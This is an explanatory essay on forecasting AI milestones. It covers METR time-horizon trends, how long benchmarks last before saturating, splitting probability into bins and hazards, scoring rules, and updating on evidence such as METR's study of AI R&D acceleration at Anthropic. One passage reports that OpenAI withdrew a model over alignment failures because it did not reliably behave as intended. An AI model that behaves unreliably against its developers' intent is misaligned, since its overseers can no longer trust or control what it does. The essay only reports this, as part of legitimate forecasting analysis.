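METR's January set has 228 tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, and it estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model can't do to find the limit of the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of 12 hours for that model had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR has since warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

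Some doublings of the time horizon may be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 models and found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models were crossing this easy range in 2024, which could explain some of the speed-up since then, but probably not all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. Both are beyond the easy range, yet the horizon still doubled every 3.7 months between them.

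The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or five months at the faster rate. Taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%. These shifts matter a lot to an employer who wants to know when AI can do a day's work, but hardly at all for a question that resolves on METR's published figure, because METR measures the starting point and the target in the same way.

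METR's tasks also aren't typical work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that many of them are contrived and that the people METR timed are a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. It also says that its times resemble those of a new hire who doesn't know the project, so they probably overstate how long an expert would need.

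These errors determine how wide the forecast should be. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, roughly a factor of two in each direction. If the estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview is equally uncertain, the starting point could be off by one doubling, which would move a forecast of 5.7 months by 4.2 months either way. Uncertainty in the doubling time since 2023 adds little more than a month to that forecast, but about five months to the forecast for the 160-hour target, and the choice of window can add far more. As the target date gets more distant, the slope of the line therefore replaces its starting point as the main source of uncertainty. Starting from the fitted line is safer than starting from the latest record, since a record score is more likely than an ordinary one to have benefited from luck.

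### How long hard tests have lasted

A forecaster can also ignore the trend and ask how long similar tests took to saturate, meaning that scores came so close to the maximum that the test no longer separated the best models. This is called the outside view. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated 14 months later. ARC-AGI-2 was released in March 2025, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it 16 months later. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

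Averaging only the finished tests gives a lifetime that is too short, because it leaves out tests that models still fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of difficult academic questions, came out in January 2025 and was still far from saturated a year later, so it should be counted as lasting "more than 12 months". The original ARC test came out in 2019 and lasted about five years before a system reached 85%. A fairer list would include every hard test from a chosen year, whatever happened to it afterwards. That includes tests like SWE-bench Verified, which stopped being useful because of faulty problems before any model reached 90%.

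Fame biases the list in both directions. People remember tests with dramatic results, which favours short lifetimes, but also tests with a reputation for being impossible, which may have lasted unusually long. A more serious problem is that nearly all these tests have answers a computer can check, which also makes the skills they measure easier to train. Their lifetimes are therefore weak evidence about milestones that depend on someone's judgement. For a new test with checkable answers, one to two years from launch to near-saturation is a reasonable central guess, as long as the forecast allows for another test that lasts five years.

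### Where extrapolation fails

A test can overstate a model's ability if its questions have leaked into the training data. Sarma and colleagues say that researchers have documented such contamination across widely used tests. Contamination makes a model reach a given score sooner without speeding up progress in the ability the score is supposed to represent.

Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect near the top, because they put a ceiling on scores below 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, the ceiling was about 84%, so the odds in the log-odds calculation become the score divided by 84 minus the score. In the earlier example, the odds are now 10/74, 20/64 and 80/4, and the wait from 20% to 80% grows from 20.5 months to about 30. A forecaster who doesn't know about the faulty problems will predict the 80% score about nine months too early.

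Scores also depend on effort and money. iXBT reports that AI agents at OpenAI work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from half of one. Anyone who extends a trend from a period of rising budgets assumes that budgets will keep rising. Companies can also change their priorities, and scores on a neglected test may rise suddenly once a laboratory starts training for it.

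For some milestones there is no trend to extrapolate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the AI of 2027, because benchmarks hard enough to challenge it didn't exist yet. A general index helps only if it tracks the ability in question. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. To predict when AI will meet that standard, a forecaster has to estimate the gap between it and the index, and can't get that estimate from the index's trend.

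### Slower or faster from here

METR fits an exponential curve to its time horizons because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. It rejects an S-shaped curve because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. A slowdown could therefore be close without showing in the chart, and any argument that one is coming has to rest on other evidence.

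Some of that evidence concerns money and computing power. Companies made rapid gains by expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for correct results. They used little computing power for this training at first, but once it takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

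Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply where nobody can check success quickly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

Naam's main evidence is the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He says OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend.

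The choice of 80% has a large effect on that result. A forecaster can make a rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks by assigning each group its middle length and drawing a straight log-odds line through the two. The 80% horizon then rises from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, which would mean a doubling every 19 months. The 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 133, a doubling every five months. Agents improved a great deal at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones. At the 80% horizon's pace, they would need nearly seven years to reach 80% on the four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas extending the success rate on those tasks gave 11 months. The shorter estimate stays closer to the data because it doesn't require extending a curve from hours down to minutes. But the two estimates come from the same four percentages and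 differ by about six years, so a forecaster needs more data before trusting either.

The main evidence for acceleration is a study METR carried out inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. If horizons doubled every 2.1 months instead of every 4.2, they would reach the 160-hour target in spring 2027 instead of spring 2028.

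Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". METR warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

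The result also depends on which models go into the chart. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and no change of pace, but argues that its unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the web forum LessWrong, redrew the chart with different sets of models and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. Whether the slope changed matters most for distant milestones, because a jump brings all later dates forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more than near ones.

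METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months but said it wasn't confident in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the study. For a test with checkable answers and a target less than a year away, the recent pace is the better starting point, with some allowance for faster progress. A forecast for a milestone that requires reliable work on ordinary tasks needs to draw on records of such work, even though those records cover only a few months so far.

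## Dividing the future into bins and giving each a probability

A projected date such as May 2028 is only the middle of a forecast. To describe the rest, a forecaster divides the future into *bins*, non-overlapping periods that together cover every outcome, and gives each a probability. The probabilities must add up to 100%.

A small Metaculus question, *When will the New York Times publish an article* (2024), works this way. It opened on 9 April 2024 and is about when the newspaper will publish an article "that it claims or acknowledges is 100% written by AI". The March 2025 figures below come from 13 people. The June 2026 figures come from 18 people and appeared beside a related Metaculus question, *When will LessWrong first curate an AI-written post*.

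| Bin | 3 March 2025 | 4 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2025 | 25.2% | 0.1% |
| 2026–2027 | 45.4% | 61.7% |
| 2028–2029 | 19.2% | 28% |
| 2030 or later | 7.3% | 10.2% |

### Where to put the boundaries

The best boundaries between bins are dates when someone has to make a decision that depends on the forecast. A company that must decide at the end of 2027 whether to renew its translators' contract needs a bin that ends then. A bin covering 2027 and 2028 won't help, however accurate its probability, because it doesn't separate the chance of the capability arriving before the decision from the chance of it arriving after.

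Record scores usually come with the release of a new model, so milestones are most likely to be reached around releases. If a boundary between bins falls in the middle of an expected release season, a three-week delay can move the milestone into the next bin and make a good forecast look bad. Boundaries are safer in the quieter months between model generations.

Bins should be narrow where the probability is concentrated. The New York Times question used one-year bins for the near future and two-year bins after that, which was sensible in 2024. But the one-year bins have expired, and by June 2026 a single two-year bin held 62% of the probability.

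Overlapping bins are a worse mistake. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll from a 2006 AI conference that asked when we would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought. The options included "within the next 10 years", "within the next 25 years" and "within the next 50 years". Someone who expected it in eight years could truthfully have picked any of these three.

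The last bin has to be open-ended and include "never", as in the Millennium forecast. The New York Times question uses "2030 or later" for this. Another question in the 2006 poll, about machines simulating every aspect of human intelligence, had separate options for "more than 50 years" and "never", and each got 41% of the votes. The distinction interests planners, but nobody can score it, because there is no date on which "never" can be confirmed.

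Leaving out "never" answers makes forecasters look more confident than they are. Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 experts in 2012 and 2013, asking for the year by which human-level AI would have a 90% chance of existing. The median answer was 2075, but it excluded 28 people who had ticked "never", meaning that the probability would never reach 90%. Counting their answers as later than any named year would have made the median later.

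### Hazards

Many people find it easier to think about one year at a time. Suppose 2028 begins and no AI has reached the milestone. How likely is it to happen that year? The answer is the *hazard*, the probability that the milestone arrives in a period, given that it has not arrived before. Three formulas connect hazards to the other probabilities:

bin probability = hazard × (1 − cumulative probability at the end of the previous bin)

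cumulative probability after *k* bins = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₖ)

hazard = bin probability / (1 − cumulative probability at the end of the previous bin)

Here is a forecaster who thinks the hazard will be 20% in 2027, 30% in 2028 and 40% in 2029:

| Year | Hazard | Bin probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 30% | 30% × 80% = 24% | 44% |
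| 2029 | 40% | 40% × 56% = 22.4% | 66.4% |
| 2030 or later, or never | | 33.6% | 100% |

Adding the three hazards to get a 90% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2029 would be wrong, because the 40% applies only if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028. For the same reason, the 2029 bin has a lower probability than the 2028 bin even though its hazard is higher.

The third formula calculates hazards from the published bin probabilities. In the June 2026 forecast, the hazard for 2028–2029 is 28 / (28 + 10.2), or 73%. To compare bins of different lengths, a forecaster can convert each hazard to a yearly rate with 1 − (1 − *h*)^(1/years). The 73% hazard becomes 48% a year. The 62% hazard for 2026–2027 covered only the 19 months that were left, so it becomes about 46% a year. The forecasters therefore saw a nearly even chance each year that the newspaper would do it, if it hadn't already.

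When a bin expires, the simplest update is to delete it and scale up the others until they add up to 100%, which leaves the later hazards unchanged. Doing this to the March 2025 figures gives 63%, 27% and 10%, almost exactly the June 2026 forecast. The match is partly luck, but it would be expected if the forecasters had learned nothing in those 15 months except that no article had appeared. The last bin was at 21.6% on 2 November 2025, and on Metaculus it was at 13.6% on 7 June 2026, only three days after the figure in the table. With so few forecasters, differences of a few points mean little.

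### From a trend to bins

A forecaster can turn a trend projection into bins by estimating its error. For example, METR's May 2026 figure and the doubling time since 2023 imply that AI will reach an 80% time horizon of 160 hours in 24.5 months. Using the doubling time from METR's full history makes the wait 1.5 times as long, and using only the models since 2024 makes it about two-thirds as long.

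A forecaster might decide that there is a 10% chance of a wait shorter than the fast version and a 10% chance of one longer than the slow version. If errors in the wait are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, that gives a standard deviation of about 0.32. Allowing for measurement error as well raises it to about 0.35. The probability that the milestone arrives within *t* months of May 2026 is then

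Φ( ln(*t* / 24.5) / 0.35 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate. The end of 2028 is 31.8 months after the starting date, so the bracket comes to 0.745 and the probability to 77%. Repeating this at each boundary and subtracting gives the "trend holds" column:

| Arrival | Trend holds | Trend breaks | 80% holds, 20% breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 27% | 5% | 23% |
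| 2028 | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| 2029 | 18% | 10% | 16% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 5% | 75% | 19% |

The formula assumes that the horizon keeps growing exponentially, with only the rate uncertain. The "trend breaks" column is a guess at what happens if growth stops, and giving that column a weight of 20% nearly quadruples the probability in the last bin. The forecaster could add a column for faster growth in the same way, which would move probability into the earliest bin.

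The 20% allowance can't be read off a chart, but leaving it out amounts to choosing 0%, which is much harder to defend. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions*, relying partly on METR's trend, gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Part of the remaining 25% is a similar allowance, in case the author is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

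### How the format changes the answer

That blog post gives years for fixed probabilities. The author could also have given probabilities for fixed years, or filled in bins. Fixed years suit a planner with a deadline, and fixed probabilities suit one who can tolerate a certain risk and wants to know how long the risk will stay below that level. Bins make people distribute the whole 100%. In principle, all three formats express the same belief, so the choice shouldn't affect the forecast.

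The format of the question can change the forecast. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, it randomly assigned each of them one of two formats. Half gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the average curve reached 50% at 17 years among researchers who gave years and at 34 years among those who gave probabilities.

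Asking researchers for a year and asking them for a probability produce different forecasts even in the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) examined in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so curve fitting doesn't explain the gap. Researchers asked for the year with a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years away. Those asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of only 30%, and the median didn't reach 50% until the 40-year question. The gap was even wider for the automation of every occupation, where the median year for a 50% chance was 70 years away but the median probability within 50 years was only 10%.

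Earlier surveys found the same thing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the question format affected the answers to every prediction question. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, asking for years produced timelines 57% shorter than asking for probabilities, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

Nobody knows why asking for a probability and asking for a year produce different forecasts. Perhaps a sceptic can easily type "0%" but has trouble naming a year for something that may never happen. At least half of the researchers who had to give a probability said there was no chance of automating every occupation within ten years. Among those who had to name a year, a few typed numbers so large that the mean answer for a 50% chance was 784,000 years. Milder sceptics may have settled for a round number like 50 or 100.

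Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight. Their widely quoted date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date had moved since the previous survey, in 2022. The forecast probably did get earlier, though, because even the later of the two formats gave an earlier date than the combined forecast of 2022. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date moved again, to 2042, in AI Impacts' newest survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024. This five-year change is meaningful only if the two surveys combined the formats in the same way.

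A gap of 10 or 15 years between two forecasts may therefore be due only to the format in which the forecasters had to answer.

### The pull towards equal shares

People asked to divide probability among several bins lean towards giving each an equal share, so their answers depend partly on how someone else chose the bins. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*.

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated a set of experiments from 2003, this time with 603 Americans. In one, participants read part of a recommendation letter and gave the probability that the candidate would get the job. Half saw wording that suggested two outcomes, an offer or no offer, and half saw wording that suggested ten. The median answer was 70% with two outcomes and 50% with ten, and the means were 60% and 48%. The effect was generally smaller than in the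 original experiments, and it didn't appear when people chose between a sure payment and a bet instead of stating a probability.

A simple model treats each answer as a weighted average of what the person believes and an equal share, which is 100% divided by the number of outcomes. The equal share is 50% with two outcomes and 10% with ten. The mean answers differ by about 12 points and the equal shares by 40, so the equal share has a weight of about 0.31 and the underlying belief is 64%. The same calculation on the study's other questions gives weights from 0.04 to 0.47.

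Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that a milestone will arrive in 2027 or 2028, but gives a weight of 0.3 to an even split across the bins when answering. If those two years are one bin out of four, the forecaster will say 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 25% = 28.5%. If they are two bins out of five, the forecaster will give them a total of 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 40% = 33%. Splitting the near future into narrow bins therefore makes the milestone look closer, which is a problem because planners often need those narrow bins.

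Question writers can choose boundaries that make the bins about equally likely on a rough first guess, so that a pull towards equal shares does little harm. They can also give different bins to two random halves of a group. If the halves disagree about the same period, they can use the model above to estimate the weight on equal shares and correct for it. A forecaster working alone can ask a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the milestone will arrive before 2029, and compare the probability of yes with the total for the bins before 2029.

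None of Ding and Feldman's participants was forecasting AI, so the size of the effect on an AI question is uncertain. Ding and Feldman mention later research, including work by Fox and Clemen, on how expertise and confidence influence the effect. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a model of how people judge probabilities, reports that the effect is stronger when people know less. A forecaster with a good trend line should therefore be less affected than one who is guessing.

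### Scoring the bins

The *ranked probability score* compares the cumulative forecast with what happened at the end of each bin, squares the differences and adds them up. Lower is better. Suppose the milestone in the hazard example arrives in 2028. By the end of 2027 the forecaster had given it 20%, and it hadn't arrived. By the end of 2028 the forecast was 44%, and by the end of 2029 it was 66.4%, and at both dates it had arrived. The score is

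(0.2 − 0)² + (0.44 − 1)² + (0.664 − 1)² = 0.04 + 0.314 + 0.113 ≈ 0.47.

Some people divide the total by the number of boundaries, which gives 0.16 here. Each term in the total is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question about whether the milestone has arrived by the date of that boundary. The Brier score is proper, so the total is too.

The logarithmic score looks only at the bin that came true. It treats the same forecast differently:

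| Milestone arrives | Ranked probability score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.07 | −1.61 |
| 2028 | 0.47 | −1.43 |
| 2029 | 0.35 | −1.50 |
| 2030 or later, or never | 0.67 | −1.09 |

The logarithmic score is best if the milestone falls in the last bin, because that bin has the most probability. The ranked probability score is best if the milestone falls in 2029, which contains the forecast's median.

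The choice between the logarithmic score and the ranked probability score matters most when forecasters gave the correct bin the same probability. If two people each put 24% on 2028 and the milestone arrives that year, both get a logarithmic score of −1.43, however they spread the other 76%. If the first split it evenly between 2027 and 2029 and the second put it all on 2030 or later, their ranked probability scores are 0.29 and 1.16. Lower is better, so this score is fairer to the first person, who was off by a year at most.

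That person had also given no probability to 2030 or later. If the milestone had not arrived before 2030, their logarithmic score would have been minus infinity, while their ranked probability score would have been a finite 1.53. So the ranked probability score suits planners who care how far off a predicted date was, and the logarithmic score is better for identifying people who rule outcomes out.

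Bins of unequal length distort the ranked probability score, because it gives each boundary the same weight regardless of how many months separate them. If the New York Times article appears in 2028 or 2029, the June 2026 forecast will score 0.39, nearly all of it from the boundary at the end of 2027. Scoring the cumulative probability at evenly spaced dates would give each year the same weight, but it would require an assumption about how the probability is spread within each bin.

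### Checking the numbers before using them

A forecaster can test a set of bins by finding the date when the cumulative probability passes 50% and comparing it with their instinctive estimate of that date. In the hazard example, the bins give around April 2029. If the forecaster's instinctive estimate is 2031, either the bins or the instinct must be wrong. Someone working alone can look for the cause of such a contradiction, which a survey team can't do because it can only average the answers it receives.

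Calculating yearly hazards can reveal patterns in a forecast that the forecaster didn't intend. A hazard that goes from 10% to 40% and back to 10% needs a reason, such as a major release in the middle year. In the forecast from Astral Codex Ten, the hazard falls sharply. Even with the 25% up to 2027 spread over three years, it is 9% a year, then about 6% a year until 2045. The author's reason is that a shortage of computing power from about 2028 could slow progress. The mixed forecast for the 160-hour horizon has a similar fall, from 55% in 2028 to 46% in 2029, because if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the chance that the trend has broken rises from 20% to nearly half.

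The last bin, "later or never", deserves the most suspicion because software sometimes shrinks it without anyone noticing. Adamczewski describes a researcher in the AI Impacts survey who gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years. The fitted curve raised that to 99.98%, which almost eliminated the 10% the researcher had left for the last bin. Adamczewski found that better curves barely changed the survey's overall results, but a planner relying on one person's forecast could be badly misled.

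More often the forecaster is to blame, for putting too little probability in the last bin. That bin has to cover every late date as well as the chance that the milestone never arrives. The 10% on the New York Times question looks low because the article's appearance depends on the newspaper's editors as well as on AI, and the editors can refuse to publish it indefinitely. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that they will never publish it has to put at least 20% in the last bin.

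## Deciding how far new evidence should move the forecast

New models and test results come out every few weeks, and a forecaster has to decide how much each one matters. Forecasters can measure this with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is on either a fast or a slow trend and considers them equally likely. On the fast trend, the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. On the slow trend, it has a 30% chance. The forecast is the average:

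0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

Then a new model gets a score that was three times as likely on the fast trend as on the slow one. The forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so the odds of the fast trend go from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75%. The new forecast is

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 30% = 67.5%.

Evidence about which trend is right cannot push this forecast above 80%, the probability under the fast trend. To go higher, the forecaster has to add an even faster trend or raise that 80%.

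A result that everyone expected should hardly move the forecast. Suppose the next model has a 95% chance of setting a record on the fast trend and a 90% chance on the slow one. If it sets a record, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06 and the forecast rises from 55% to 55.7%. If it doesn't, the ratio is one half (5% divided by 10%) and the forecast falls to 46.7%. The likely small rise and the unlikely large fall cancel out on average. This is always true of correct updating, so anyone who expects the next result to bring their date forward should have brought it forward already.

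Unreliable evidence can't have a large likelihood ratio, however dramatic it looks. METR's study at Anthropic found a 1.9-fold speed-up. Taken at face value with its 95% interval, that result is more than a thousand times as likely if the pace doubled as if it didn't change. But if the index had a 20% chance of showing such a speed-up even when the true pace hadn't changed, the ratio could be at most 100% to 20%, or 5. Some allowance like this is reasonable, because METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

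Forecasters can multiply the ratios of several results only if each result adds something new. Two unrelated results, each with a ratio of 3, would raise a 25% forecast to 75%. If the second result is the same model's score on a similar test, it was largely predictable from the first, so its ratio might be 1.2 and the forecast would rise to about 55%.

### Which evidence counts for most

The table ranks eight kinds of evidence for a question about reaching a fixed score on a named test. The order is a judgement and would change for other questions.

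| Evidence, strongest first | What it can show | What would push the date later |
|---|---|---|
| Result on the milestone's own test | How far the best system is from the target | A new model gains less than the trend predicted |
| Independent replication | Whether a reported result is real | Nobody else can reproduce the result |
| Trend break across several tests | Whether the general pace has changed | Growth slows on several tests at once |
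| Result on a correlated test | Whether related abilities are improving | Related scores stall |
| Pause or withheld release | Whether companies are holding systems back | Training stops for months, or the question requires a public release |
| Spending and compute plans | Whether the growth behind the trend can continue | Companies cut budgets or delay data centres |
| Developer's own claim | What the developer believes or wants others to believe | The developer drops a target or admits a setback |
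| Demonstration or anecdote | That a system did something at least once | Very little, since a failed demonstration may be a fluke |

An apparent trend break may come from the choice of tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's disagreed because Anthropic's includes more coding and work by autonomous agents, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch AI's. He gives Anthropic's index more weight because coding matters more for AI that speeds up AI research. Someone forecasting a mathematics milestone should probably give more weight to Epoch AI's. The choice of companies matters too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included every developer's models.

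METR's study is only a partial replication. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased models. METR checked the analysis but used Anthropic's index and data. A similar finding at a second company would be much stronger evidence.

The weakest evidence in the study came from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.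 In May, METR (2026) had raised similar problems with a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, including its sample size and how it framed its questions.

Even biased surveys can be informative. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that the coding speed-up reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. If staff exaggerate by about the same amount each time, the growth is real even though the levels are wrong. But staff may also have become more enthusiastic over those months, which would make the growth look larger than it was.

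Developers can also understate what their models can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A claim is therefore most informative when the developer had a reason not to make it.

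Extending a trend already assumes that budgets will keep growing, so news about spending should move the forecast only if plans change. A large cut could slow progress even at Anthropic, though METR doesn't attribute the company's acceleration to faster growth in compute.

A withheld release can move the forecast date in either direction. In *AI #188*, thezvi reports that OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning the model didn't reliably behave as intended. That delays a milestone that requires a publicly available system. For a milestone that any system can meet, news that a stronger model exists is, if anything, a reason for an earlier date. Withheld models also leave outsiders with an outdated trend. Three of the models behind METR's estimate finished training between July and October, and Anthropic hadn't released any of them.

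Calling for a slowdown is much weaker evidence than stopping. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down, while METR was still measuring his own company's acceleration.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons along with its dates, so outsiders can check how it updates. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that three *AI 2027* authors all drifted towards later dates during 2025. In December 2025 the group released its *AI Futures Model*, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to help less with AI research before coding was fully automated.

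In 2026 its dates moved the other way. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A *superhuman AI researcher* is a higher bar, at which the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without it. These are the medians of the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleague Eli Lifland:

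| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 → mid-2028 | Early 2032 → mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 → 2027 | About 2030 → 2027 |

The AI Futures Project gave four main reasons for the April change. It had switched to METR's newer set of tasks, added three new models, and shortened its estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. These three reasons overlap heavily, because the new tasks and models are why the estimate fell. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, his impression of that one model brings his date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total change.

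The group also mentioned that some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research soon. It gave this little weight, but had a good argument for giving it some. If nobody at those companies had thought coding could be automated by 2029, that would have been strong evidence against it, so the fact that some do must be slight evidence for it.

In August the dates moved only slightly earlier. Lifland and colleagues had added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues admit in the post that they may have leaned towards numbers that confirmed their views. They also clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as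 is technically feasible, which some of them hadn't been assuming before.

The November change was mainly a response to METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

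That is a big move for a few weeks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, so raising it to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24. There must then be no more than about a 4% chance that the evidence would look this way without a real acceleration. The published part of METR's study doesn't meet that standard. Either the original 4% was too low, or the group relied on other evidence and on METR's judgement of material that Anthropic had redacted.

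Readers can't check that judgement. Mother Jones reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis. Forecasters can treat that analysis as a developer's claim unless it includes data that outsiders can check.

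thezvi barely changed his forecast after the same study, because he had expected the result. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and he had already made his big changes to the forecast. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. In the same month, Naam saw OpenAI's and Google's records of ordinary work as a reason to expect slower progress.

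### A panel that moved less

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated one question after about nine months, which shows how much a larger group changed its mind. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked its panel how big AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The answers use a ten-level scale by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people who had answered both times:

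| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

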